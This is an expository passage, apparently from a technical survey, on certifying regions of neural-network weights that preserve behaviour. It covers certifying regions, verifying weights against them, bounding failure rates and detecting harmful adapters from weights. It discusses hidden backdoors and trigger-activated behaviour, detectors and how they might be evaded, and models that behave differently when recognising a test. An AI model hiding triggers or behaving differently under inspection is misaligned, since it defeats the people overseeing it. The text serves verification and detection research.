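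The closest existing method comes from Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They score a model with weights θ by a function φ(θ, x, y), where x is an input, y is the correct answer and lower scores are better. In their experiments the average of φ is the error rate. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

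E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs and δ is the highest acceptable error. With δ = 0.1, every model in T is right at least 90% of the time. If R is the region of all weights that meet this specification, T is a connected piece of R around θ.

The set containing only θ qualifies, but it allows no updates, so the aim is to find the largest T. Finding it exactly is intractable because R can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider only simple shapes. A box gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. A zonotope is more flexible because its slanted sides can also limit combinations of weights.

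### Bounding the outputs over a whole box

A box contains infinitely many weight settings, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead calculates a range that must contain the output of every setting in the box.

The ReLU unit from the first section had weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. Suppose each can vary by up to 0.15. For the input (1, 1), the smallest possible sum is 1.85 − 1.15 + 0.35 = 1.05 and the largest is 2.15 − 0.85 + 0.65 = 1.95. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the output is between 1.05 and 1.95. For the input (1, 3), the sum lies between 1.85 − 3.45 + 0.35 = −1.25 and 2.15 − 2.55 + 0.65 = 0.25, so the output lies between 0 and 0.25. If the specification requires at least 1 for the first input and at most 0.25 for the second, every combination of weights and bias within these ranges meets it.

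In a deeper network, these output ranges become the input ranges of the next layer, where both the weights and the activations vary. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and the activation it multiplies lies between 3 and 4, their product lies between −4 and 8, because the extreme products occur at the ends of the ranges. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. It assumes that the activation function never decreases as its input rises, although there are ways to relax this assumption.

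For a classifier, the last step compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class scores highest even then, no weight setting in the box misclassifies that example. The share of examples that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the whole box.

The guaranteed range of outputs can be much wider than the true one. Suppose a unit's output varies between 0.9 and 1.1, two later units each copy it, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider, and that ranges in the early layers loosen them most. In a deep network, the early layers'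 weights may end up being allowed almost no change.

Even an exact bound must cover the worst direction of weight change, so in a wide layer each weight's range must be much smaller than the random noise the layer would usually tolerate.

### Finding a large and useful box

Giving every weight the same range makes the box smaller than it needs to be. In the one-unit example, the input (1, 3) multiplies the second weight by 3, so changes to that weight affect the output more. The largest box centred on the original weights that meets both requirements lets the second weight vary by 0.125 and the other two numbers by 0.1875 each. Its volume is 30% larger than that of the box with equal ranges.

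For a real network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for such a box with a primal-dual search, which works on

size of T + λ(δ − error bound for T).

The search alternates between moving the edges of the box to increase this total and adjusting the penalty λ, which it raises when the error bound exceeds δ and lowers when the bound is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct class instead. At the end, a separate calculation finds the minimum accuracy that the box guarantees.

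In one test, the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task were not the largest ones, but ones found early in the search, long before the volume stopped growing. Later growth seemed mainly to widen the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the second task stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when an update arrives.

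A correction is also needed because the error bound comes from a finite sample, while the specification concerns all inputs. For N randomly drawn examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

to the error rate, where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01 this is 0.015, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy requires 91.5% on the sample. With 100 examples it is 0.15, and even a perfect result guarantees only 85%. The examples must have played no part in choosing the box, since a box fitted to a sample will look better on that sample than on new data. The result is also a guarantee about an average, and it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker picks.

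### Keeping updates inside the box

Software can easily enforce the box during training by setting any weight that moves outside its range to the nearest end of that range. For example, if an update moves the single unit to (2.5, −0.95, 0.5), the software changes it to (2.1875, −0.95, 0.5). The guarantee then holds whatever data and training method produced the update, even if someone chose the data to cause harm. A developer who wants to preserve several abilities can compute a box for each and keep updates inside their overlap, which is also a box.

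Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a model's publisher could let customers fine-tune it freely within a certified region. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers could enforce this limit, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can skip the last step, which keeps the weights inside the region.

An outsider may want proof that a developer stayed within the limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that show an update is small, low-rank or sparse without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Such a proof covers only the change in weights, so it doesn't establish how the model behaves. However, if an update is shorter than the distance from θ to the nearest face of a certified box, the new weights must lie inside the box, so the two methods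 could be combined.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small networks and on small parts of larger ones:

| Task | Model | Weights that could move |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Two small convolutional layers and a dense layer | All |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet18, about 11 million weights | The classifier at the end |
| Hate speech | Linear classifier on top of a frozen language model | The linear classifier |
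| Sentiment in several languages | Linear classifier on top of a frozen language model | The linear classifier |

On MNIST, the network learned the ten digits two at a time, and the goal was to preserve its accuracy on earlier pairs. In the hardest version, it had to recognise every digit seen so far without any label showing which pair an image came from. The method performed about as well as the usual ways of preventing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

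But staying inside the box could make learning very difficult. In one set of tests, networks confined to an ordinary box averaged 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. When the researchers used a few examples of the second pair to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%. Without those examples, freezing weights chosen for their importance to the first pair gave at most 39%. Results varied widely between runs. A developer who knows roughly what the next update is for can therefore compute a much more useful region.

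On CIFAR-10, only the final classifier's weights changed after the first task. When the task was to separate animals from other things, the method was more accurate than the other methods. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case bound.

In the hate-speech experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on one dataset of online comments, certified a region around each classifier, and updated them on five other datasets. They used five language models to turn the text into lists of numbers. The updated classifiers sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new data, but were often guaranteed to stay substantially accurate on the original comments. Classifiers trained on English reviews and then updated on other languages gave similar results.

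These experiments did not change the language models, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the work as fine-tuning foundation models. OpenAI's model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, so a two-class linear classifier on those numbers has only 6,146 weights. Interval bounds are also unusually tight for a single linear layer, because the range they give for each example is exact. They become loose only when averaged over examples, because raising a weight may hurt one example and help another, but the bound uses the weight's worst value for each.

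Certifying a model that writes text would be much harder, because each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next step. The bound would have to cover every continuation that any weights in the box might produce. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning agents. It certifies a region of weights that keeps an agent's actions safe, then trains the agent on new tasks inside that region. It also notes that the bounds loosen with depth, which limits the size of the region.

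Letting only a few weights move makes these calculations easier, but doesn't by itself guarantee how the network will behave. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, note that changing a single weight can affect a network's output across the whole input space. They correct faulty outputs by adding a small patch network that is active almost only near the faulty inputs. This controls the function directly, but the extra units put the repaired network in a different weight space.

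### Growing a box or shrinking one

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, InterContiNet, that works in the opposite direction. It starts with a large box that may contain bad settings and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy is high enough. Each new task's box must fit inside the previous one, so every later model keeps the earlier guarantees.

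In one experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, classifying pictures of clothing. Requiring 95% of those correct answers to stay correct guarantees an accuracy of about 90.5%. Lowering the requirement to 5% made the guarantee nearly worthless, but accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout training. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a model will get worse. These guarantees apply to the training examples and are not corrected for new data.

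Here too, the restriction greatly reduced learning. In the hardest version of the MNIST test, InterContiNet averaged 40.7% accuracy after all five tasks, while a network trained on all the digits together reached 98.5%. InterContiNet also can't handle batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages that future data will change. ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, but freezing everything below the final classifier avoids the problem.

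Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that InterContiNet's boxes often shrank until the weights could barely move, and that its results depended heavily on the learning rate. In a test with two MNIST tasks, their own method computed its region in 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet. They chose the networks and ran the comparison themselves, so InterContiNet might do better with more careful tuning. But shrinking can stop at any acceptable box, however small, and growing the box does address that problem.

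### Starting from the specification

Both methods owe much to work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed setting. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, wanted to know how likely a network drawn from such a distribution is to be safe. They define the maximal safe set as

H = {w : f_w(x) is in S for every x in X},

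where X is a set of inputs and S is a set of safe outputs. The answer is the total probability of H. Unlike a guarantee about average accuracy, this specification covers every input in X, including those that nobody has tested.

Computing H exactly is infeasible in general, so Wicker and colleagues build part of it. They draw a weight setting at random, put a box around it, and propagate the ranges of the weights and inputs through the network. If all the possible outputs are safe, they keep the box. After thousands of draws, they merge overlapping boxes and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the probability of H. They use many boxes because H is generally not connected.

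For a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, the method computed lower bounds on the probability that a network drawn at random from the trained distribution is safe. Across four safety properties, these bounds ranged from 97% to 99.99% and took 26 to 136 seconds to compute. Using sloping lines instead of intervals gave slightly tighter bounds but took about five times as long. The approach also gave useful bounds for image classifiers with about a million weights. These probabilities measure how much of the trained distribution the boxes cover. The boxes can cover nearly all of that distribution and still cover almost none of weight space.

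ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications*, don't need a trained model to start from. They rewrite the weights in new coordinates and derive a condition that guarantees the specification. In these coordinates, the settings that satisfy the condition form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside, which makes the set easy to search. They then choose a network from that set.

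This method comes closest to computing a region directly from a specification, but it was demonstrated only on networks with two inputs, two outputs and 5 or 10 hidden units. If the search finds no solution, acceptable weights may still exist, because the convex set leaves some of them out.

### Copying a certified box

For the six-weight network θ = (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3), suppose the specification requires an output of at least 15 at x = 10. If each weight can vary by up to 0.16 in either direction, the first unit contributes at least 1.84 × (8.4 − 0.16), or about 15.2, to the output, and the second always contributes 0. The whole box therefore meets the specification. Symmetries can then extend this certified box without any new bounds.

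Swapping the units turns this box into one of the same size around (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). Each setting in the new box computes the same function as the matching setting in the old one, so the proof also holds for the new box. Reordering the units in a layer of 14,336 gives about 10^53,363 boxes. Positive rescaling also turns a box into another box, although its sides change length. Rotating the weights tilts the box, and the result is a zonotope.

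An inspector can prove that a model meets the specification by finding any reordering that brings the model's weights inside the original box, without listing the copies. The inspector can search for one with the matching methods used to trace a model's descent, but if the search fails, the model may still be acceptable.

These copies cover very little of weight space. A SwiGLU layer of that width with 4,096 inputs and outputs contains about 176 million weights. If the box spans a tenth of each weight's plausible range, which is very generous, it fills one part in 10^176,160,768 of the space. All the reordered copies together fill at most one part in 10^176,107,405.

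The behaviour region may also be a tiny part of weight space, so these figures don't directly measure how much of it the copies miss. The toy network gives a clearer example of a setting they miss. Raising its first output weight from 2 to 5 gives an output of 50 at x = 10, which easily meets the specification. No reordering or positive rescaling brings this setting into the box, because those operations leave the product of the unit's input and output weights at 5, and the largest product inside the box is about 2.5. Copying a box only adds new versions of the functions it already contains, and most behaviours can come from many other functions.

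### Why a ban needs a different kind of set

All these sets are inner approximations, meaning they lie wholly inside the region they approximate. This is the right kind of error for approving updates, because the sets contain no unacceptable ones. The developer must separately test or give up any acceptable update that falls outside them.

An inner approximation of a dangerous region would be much less useful. A regulator could try to certify that every model in a box around the forbidden weights can still write exploit code. Unlike a ball, this box would never include a model that had lost the ability. But anyone could escape the ban by moving one weight just past the edge of the box, where the model would very likely still have the ability.

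A complete ban needs an outer approximation, which is a region containing every weight setting with the unwanted behaviour. Everything outside a certified safe box is such a region, because the box contains no settings with that behaviour. But banning that region would also ban almost every harmless model.

Removing more safe boxes from the banned set would make the rule less strict. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses the same logic to bound a probability from both sides. If certified safe boxes hold 70% of the probability and certified unsafe boxes hold 10%, the chance that a randomly drawn network is safe is between 70% and 90%. This can work because training concentrates the probability in a small part of weight space, which can be found by random sampling. A regulator has no such distribution for models that other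 people might train. Covering the whole weight space of a billion-weight model would take 2 to the power of one billion boxes, even if each box spanned half the range of every weight.

Some outer approximations are easy to prove but nearly useless. If every weight in the toy network is at most 0.82 in absolute value, the output at x = 10 is at most 2 × 0.82 × 9.02, or about 14.8. So every setting that gives 15 or more has a weight larger than 0.82 in absolute value. This condition covers the whole region, including all the equivalent copies, but it also covers the setting in which the first output weight is −1 and the output is −10.

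Researchers can compute better outer approximations for a different purpose, bounding how changes to the training data affect the trained model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a set that contains all the weights a training run could reach if someone tampered with a limited part of the data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses sets that contain every model training could produce if up to k examples were replaced. If such a set lies inside a certified safe box, no tampering within the assumed limit can make the trained model violate the specification. This works because the algorithm, the starting weights and the possible changes to the data are all known. A ban on a behaviour would have to cover weights from any starting point, trained by any method on any data.

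## How can one tell whether given weights lie in a behaviour region?

Almost every model an inspector receives will lie outside every certified box, so the inspector has to examine the model itself. The inspector can try to prove how the model behaves on all inputs, test it on a sample of inputs, or give its weights to a classifier trained to recognise certain behaviours.

### Proving a property of one network

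Suppose an inspector wants to prove that a submitted network computes exactly the same function as an approved one. A single input that gives different outputs proves that the two differ, and anyone can check it by running both networks. Nobody knows of similarly short evidence that works in general for proving they are the same. Problems whose "no" answers always have short evidence that a computer can check quickly form the class co-NP. The hardest problems in this class are called co-NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would lead to fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

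Wurm (2026) gives a short proof in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete, a result Wurm first published in 2024. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause is a standard hard problem. Wurm turns the formula into a ReLU network that has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and counts the satisfied clauses. With m clauses, the last unit subtracts m − 1 from the count and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 when every clause holds and 0 when any clause fails. Inputs other than 0 and 1 never give a higher count than the 0-or-1 inputs they round to.

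The formula has no solution exactly when this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. With 100 variables, the network might output 0 for all but one of about 10^30 true-or-false inputs, and a correct equivalence test must not miss that one. Deciding whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within fixed limits for every allowed input is also co-NP-complete. Checking membership in a behaviour region is a problem of this kind when the specification must hold for every input rather than on average.

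Searching for a hidden trigger is harder still. Wurm considers triggers that overwrite part of the input, such as a few pixels, with values from a fixed list and force one answer whatever the rest of the input contains. After guessing the right trigger, an inspector still has to prove that it works on every input containing it. Wurm shows that even a machine that instantly answered any co-NP question would not make this search fast, unless a widely held assumption about complexity classes is false.

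### When the weights can vary too

Certifying a box is a different problem because the weights inside it are unknown. One must determine whether any weight setting in the box can produce a bad output on some allowed input. Wurm studied this problem for networks without activation functions. With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether any allowed input produces a bad output.

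When weights are free to vary, a network's output can contain products of them. If an input of 1 passes through a weight p and then a weight q, the output is pq, and requiring an output of 1 gives the equation pq = 1. Other outputs can express sums such as p + q = s. These products and sums can encode any system of polynomial equations. The class ∃ℝ ("existential theory of the reals") contains the problems that reduce to asking whether such equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. It includes every problem in NP (the class whose "yes" answers have short evidence) and probably harder ones. Wurm proved that the box question is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in this class. Proving that a whole box of ReLU networks is safe is correspondingly hard.

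The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the box is made smaller by shrinking each weight's range in proportion to, say, one over the square of the number of weights. The proof needs some weights to appear in two places in the network, and Wurm leaves open the case where each appears only once. Real architectures often reuse weights. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same weights across an image, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token.

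The interval bounds behind locally invariant domains avoid this difficulty only because they may fail to certify a box that is in fact safe.

### What these results mean for real models

Worst-case hardness means that, under the usual assumptions, no method is both fast and correct on every network. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify, because Wurm's networks encode logic puzzles and a trained network may have a structure that makes proofs easier. Random variation in the weights is not enough to make verification easy, however. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that exact verification of ReLU networks stays hard on average after random noise is added to every weight, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

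For large language models, specifying the behaviour is an obstacle even before the complexity of checking for it. Wurm's results concern bad outputs that linear inequalities can describe, such as one score exceeding another, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a text is working exploit code.

Whether given weights lie in a behaviour region is decidable in principle if prompts and outputs have limited length. A network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so a language model with a limit on its output always stops. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^5,000 prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and an inspector could in principle run them all, although this would be hopeless in practice. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether the function that program computes has a given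 property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. But the theorem's proof relies on programs that may run forever. The theorem does become relevant if the model can use tools with unlimited time and memory, because the model is then part of a program that may never stop.

### Behaviour that no efficient examiner can detect

Someone may also build a network to defeat inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Under the same assumption, an examiner who lacks the key and can only query the classifier cannot efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

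Undetectability has been proved for two simple types of model, even against efficient examiners who can see the weights and the training data. An efficient examiner is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The first type of model uses random Fourier features, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The second is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random units, and the proof assumes that finding a particular kind of hidden pattern in noisy data is hard. These results do not cover language models trained in the ordinary way.

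Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that if a model can learn which inputs trigger a backdoor solely from the labels of its training examples, an inspector with equally many labelled examples can learn this too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and stayed impossible to reconstruct. But an inspector who doesn't yet know whether a backdoor exists will rarely have labelled examples of its triggers.

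*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that an inspector can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, using only queries to the model. This depends on the correct answers to the task having a suitable mathematical structure, which answers to open-ended chatbot requests may not have.

### How much does a clean test run prove?

Testing a sample of prompts avoids these difficulties by giving up certainty. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts in some distribution. If the inspector draws n prompts independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

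(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the inspector can put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker bound of 2.2%, because it must also hold for samples with many failures.

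A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%.

When failures are common, the number of tests needed depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Suppose a model belongs to the region if it solves at least half of a large set of tasks. If it solves 55% of a sample, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 600 tasks are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its true score is above half. If it solves 51%, about 15,000 are needed.

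These limits apply only to the distribution from which the inspector drew the prompts. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a trillion, 3,000 random tests have about a one in 300 million chance of including such a prompt. Someone who knows the trigger can use it every time, so for that user the failure rate is 100%. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a bank that checks a loan classifier on held-out customer data. The bank can establish the classifier's average accuracy this way but will miss odd behaviour on rare applications. The limits also fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or if the inspector's inputs and way of running the model differ from those in actual use.

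A hundred rewordings of one request provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated requests, because their results are less independent. Repeated attempts to pass also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each on 3,000 fresh prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%. If the developer submits only that version, its clean record is much weaker evidence than the same record from a single attempt.

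### Why a classifier of weights has to respect symmetries

Another approach is to collect many models whose properties are known, then train a classifier to predict those properties from their weights. This is part of weight-space learning, which treats network parameters as data (*Adapters as Data*, 2026). The classifier can then screen new models without running them. This helps when running every model would take a lot of compute, or when a model's outputs would be illegal to produce.

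A classifier that reads the weights as one long list has trouble with reordered units. It may learn to recognise the six-weight network (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3) but fail on the swapped copy (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2), because nothing in its design makes it classify the two alike. A layer with thousands of units has too many orderings to train on them all.

Building the symmetry into the classifier fixes this. The classifier can apply the same calculation to each unit and add up the results, so the order of the units makes no difference. For example, multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and adding the products gives 1·2 + (−1)·3 = −1 for both versions of the toy network. Rescaling a unit doesn't change this sum either. Useful classifiers learn more informative calculations, and in deeper networks they also have to account for how the layers connect.

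Tran and colleagues list 2023 work by Navon and colleagues among the first on classifiers designed to respect reordering. They extended the idea to transformers by including the symmetries of attention, and released more than 125,000 small trained transformers to test it on. Their classifier was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting how well these models would do on new data. In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) use the same principle to process gradients, and explain that it reduces the number of parameters and the amount of training data needed.

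LoRA adapters are easier to compare than whole models. Adapters for the same frozen base model share its arrangement of units, so nobody needs to match the units first. But the two thin matrices B and A have a symmetry of their own. For any invertible matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

so the pair (BG, G⁻¹A) makes the same change to the model. At rank 8, G contains 64 free numbers for every matrix the adapter changes.

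Putterman and colleagues dealt with this by designing a classifier, GLNet, whose layers respect the symmetry. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) instead convert each adapter to a standard form before passing it to the classifier. They use the singular value decomposition of BA, whose strengths, input directions and output directions don't depend on which B and A store the change.

### What can classifiers read from an adapter?

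Han and colleagues tested the two approaches on adapters for image and language models. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For adapters trained on photographs of faces with particular attributes, W2T reached 0.896 and GLNet 0.895, while the best classifier that ignored the symmetry reached 0.607.

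On language models, W2T's performance depended on what it had to predict. It predicted the accuracy of Llama adapters on a set of science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, but its AUROC was 0.61 for identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text. A classifier can therefore predict one test score very accurately and still give little information about what a model learned.

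The UK AI Security Institute has applied this approach to adapters that make image models generate child sexual abuse material. An inspector can't test these by producing images, and uploaders' descriptions are unreliable. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) trained only harmless adapters and used the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits in place of the real target.

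Africa and colleagues' classifier uses the strongest output direction of each adapter's weight change. This direction describes what the adapter adds to the model's internal state, rather than when it does so, so changing the prompt that activates the adapter need not change the direction. The classifier distinguished adult, youth and child adapters with an AUROC of 0.993. When the adapters showed the age only after a trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83, although it was 0.96 for the child class. They compare 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for AUROC is 0.5.

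The classifier made no confident false identifications on 627 adapters unrelated to age. By the 3/n rule, its false-alarm rate on similar adapters is below about 0.5%. That could still mean up to about 300 false alarms on a platform with 63,288 image adapters, the number Africa and colleagues surveyed. This limit applies only if the platform's adapters resemble the 627, which the researchers trained themselves, using carefully chosen images.

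### Training history is not the same as behaviour

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, compared weights directly with harmful behaviour. The study used 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some were trained with ordinary fine-tuning and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The DPO training used reversed preferences, so the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers.

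The classifier separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones perfectly, though the test sets contained only two to five adapters of each kind. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Most of this correlation came from the difference between ordinary and altered adapters.

The classifier does not test membership in a behaviour region, as the average compliance rates show. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the harmful requests, those trained to prefer unhelpful answers with 15.3%, and ordinary ones with 11.2%. If a region contained every model that complied with at least 20% of these requests, a typical unhelpful adapter would be outside it, yet the classifier labelled those adapters as altered with near certainty. It had learned to recognise how a model was trained, which only partly indicates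 what the model does.

### Asking a model what changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) produce a description of a weight change instead of a score. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model so that each focused on a particular topic only after a secret numerical code. They then trained one additional adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

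Another language model scored, from 1 to 5, how closely the answers matched the true topics on 100 new copies. The average was 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 for the same question without the additional adapter. The method did not need the secret code, so it found hidden behaviour that ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss.

It could not find the code itself. A version trained to do so recovered none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be much harder than finding the behaviour it activates. For example, a program might print "yes" only when its input has a particular hash. Anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that triggers this may be practically impossible.

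### What happens on unfamiliar models?

An inspector would mostly use these classifiers on models unlike those in the training set. The table shows how well they worked after different changes. The first two rows give AUROC, and the last two give scores from 1 to 5 for Qwen3-4B.

| What the method identifies | What changed after training | Familiar case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | Base model: Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
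| Altered language adapters | Adapters made without DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hidden topic | A new kind of trigger | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| Hidden topic | Adapters trained on news stories | 4.76 | 1.25 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are closely related, so the first row is weak evidence about an unfamiliar model family. The score of 0.00 in the second row means Paul's classifier rated every adapter of the new kind as less altered than every DPO adapter. The adapters of the new kind also stopped the model from writing coherent text, so a working adapter made in another way might give a different result.

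None of these studies shows a classifier working on a separately pretrained model family absent from its training data. Africa and colleagues trained a new detector for each base model, partly because the models differ in their dimensions and number of layers. An inspector who receives a new base model may therefore have to make a new labelled collection to train a detector on. Africa and colleagues used 957 adapters for their main test, and Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660.

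Deliberate evasion is a further problem. Africa and colleagues found that their detector tolerated rescaling, quantisation and random noise as large as the weights themselves, but that two evasion methods worked moderately well. They withheld the details of those methods to avoid helping people evade detection.
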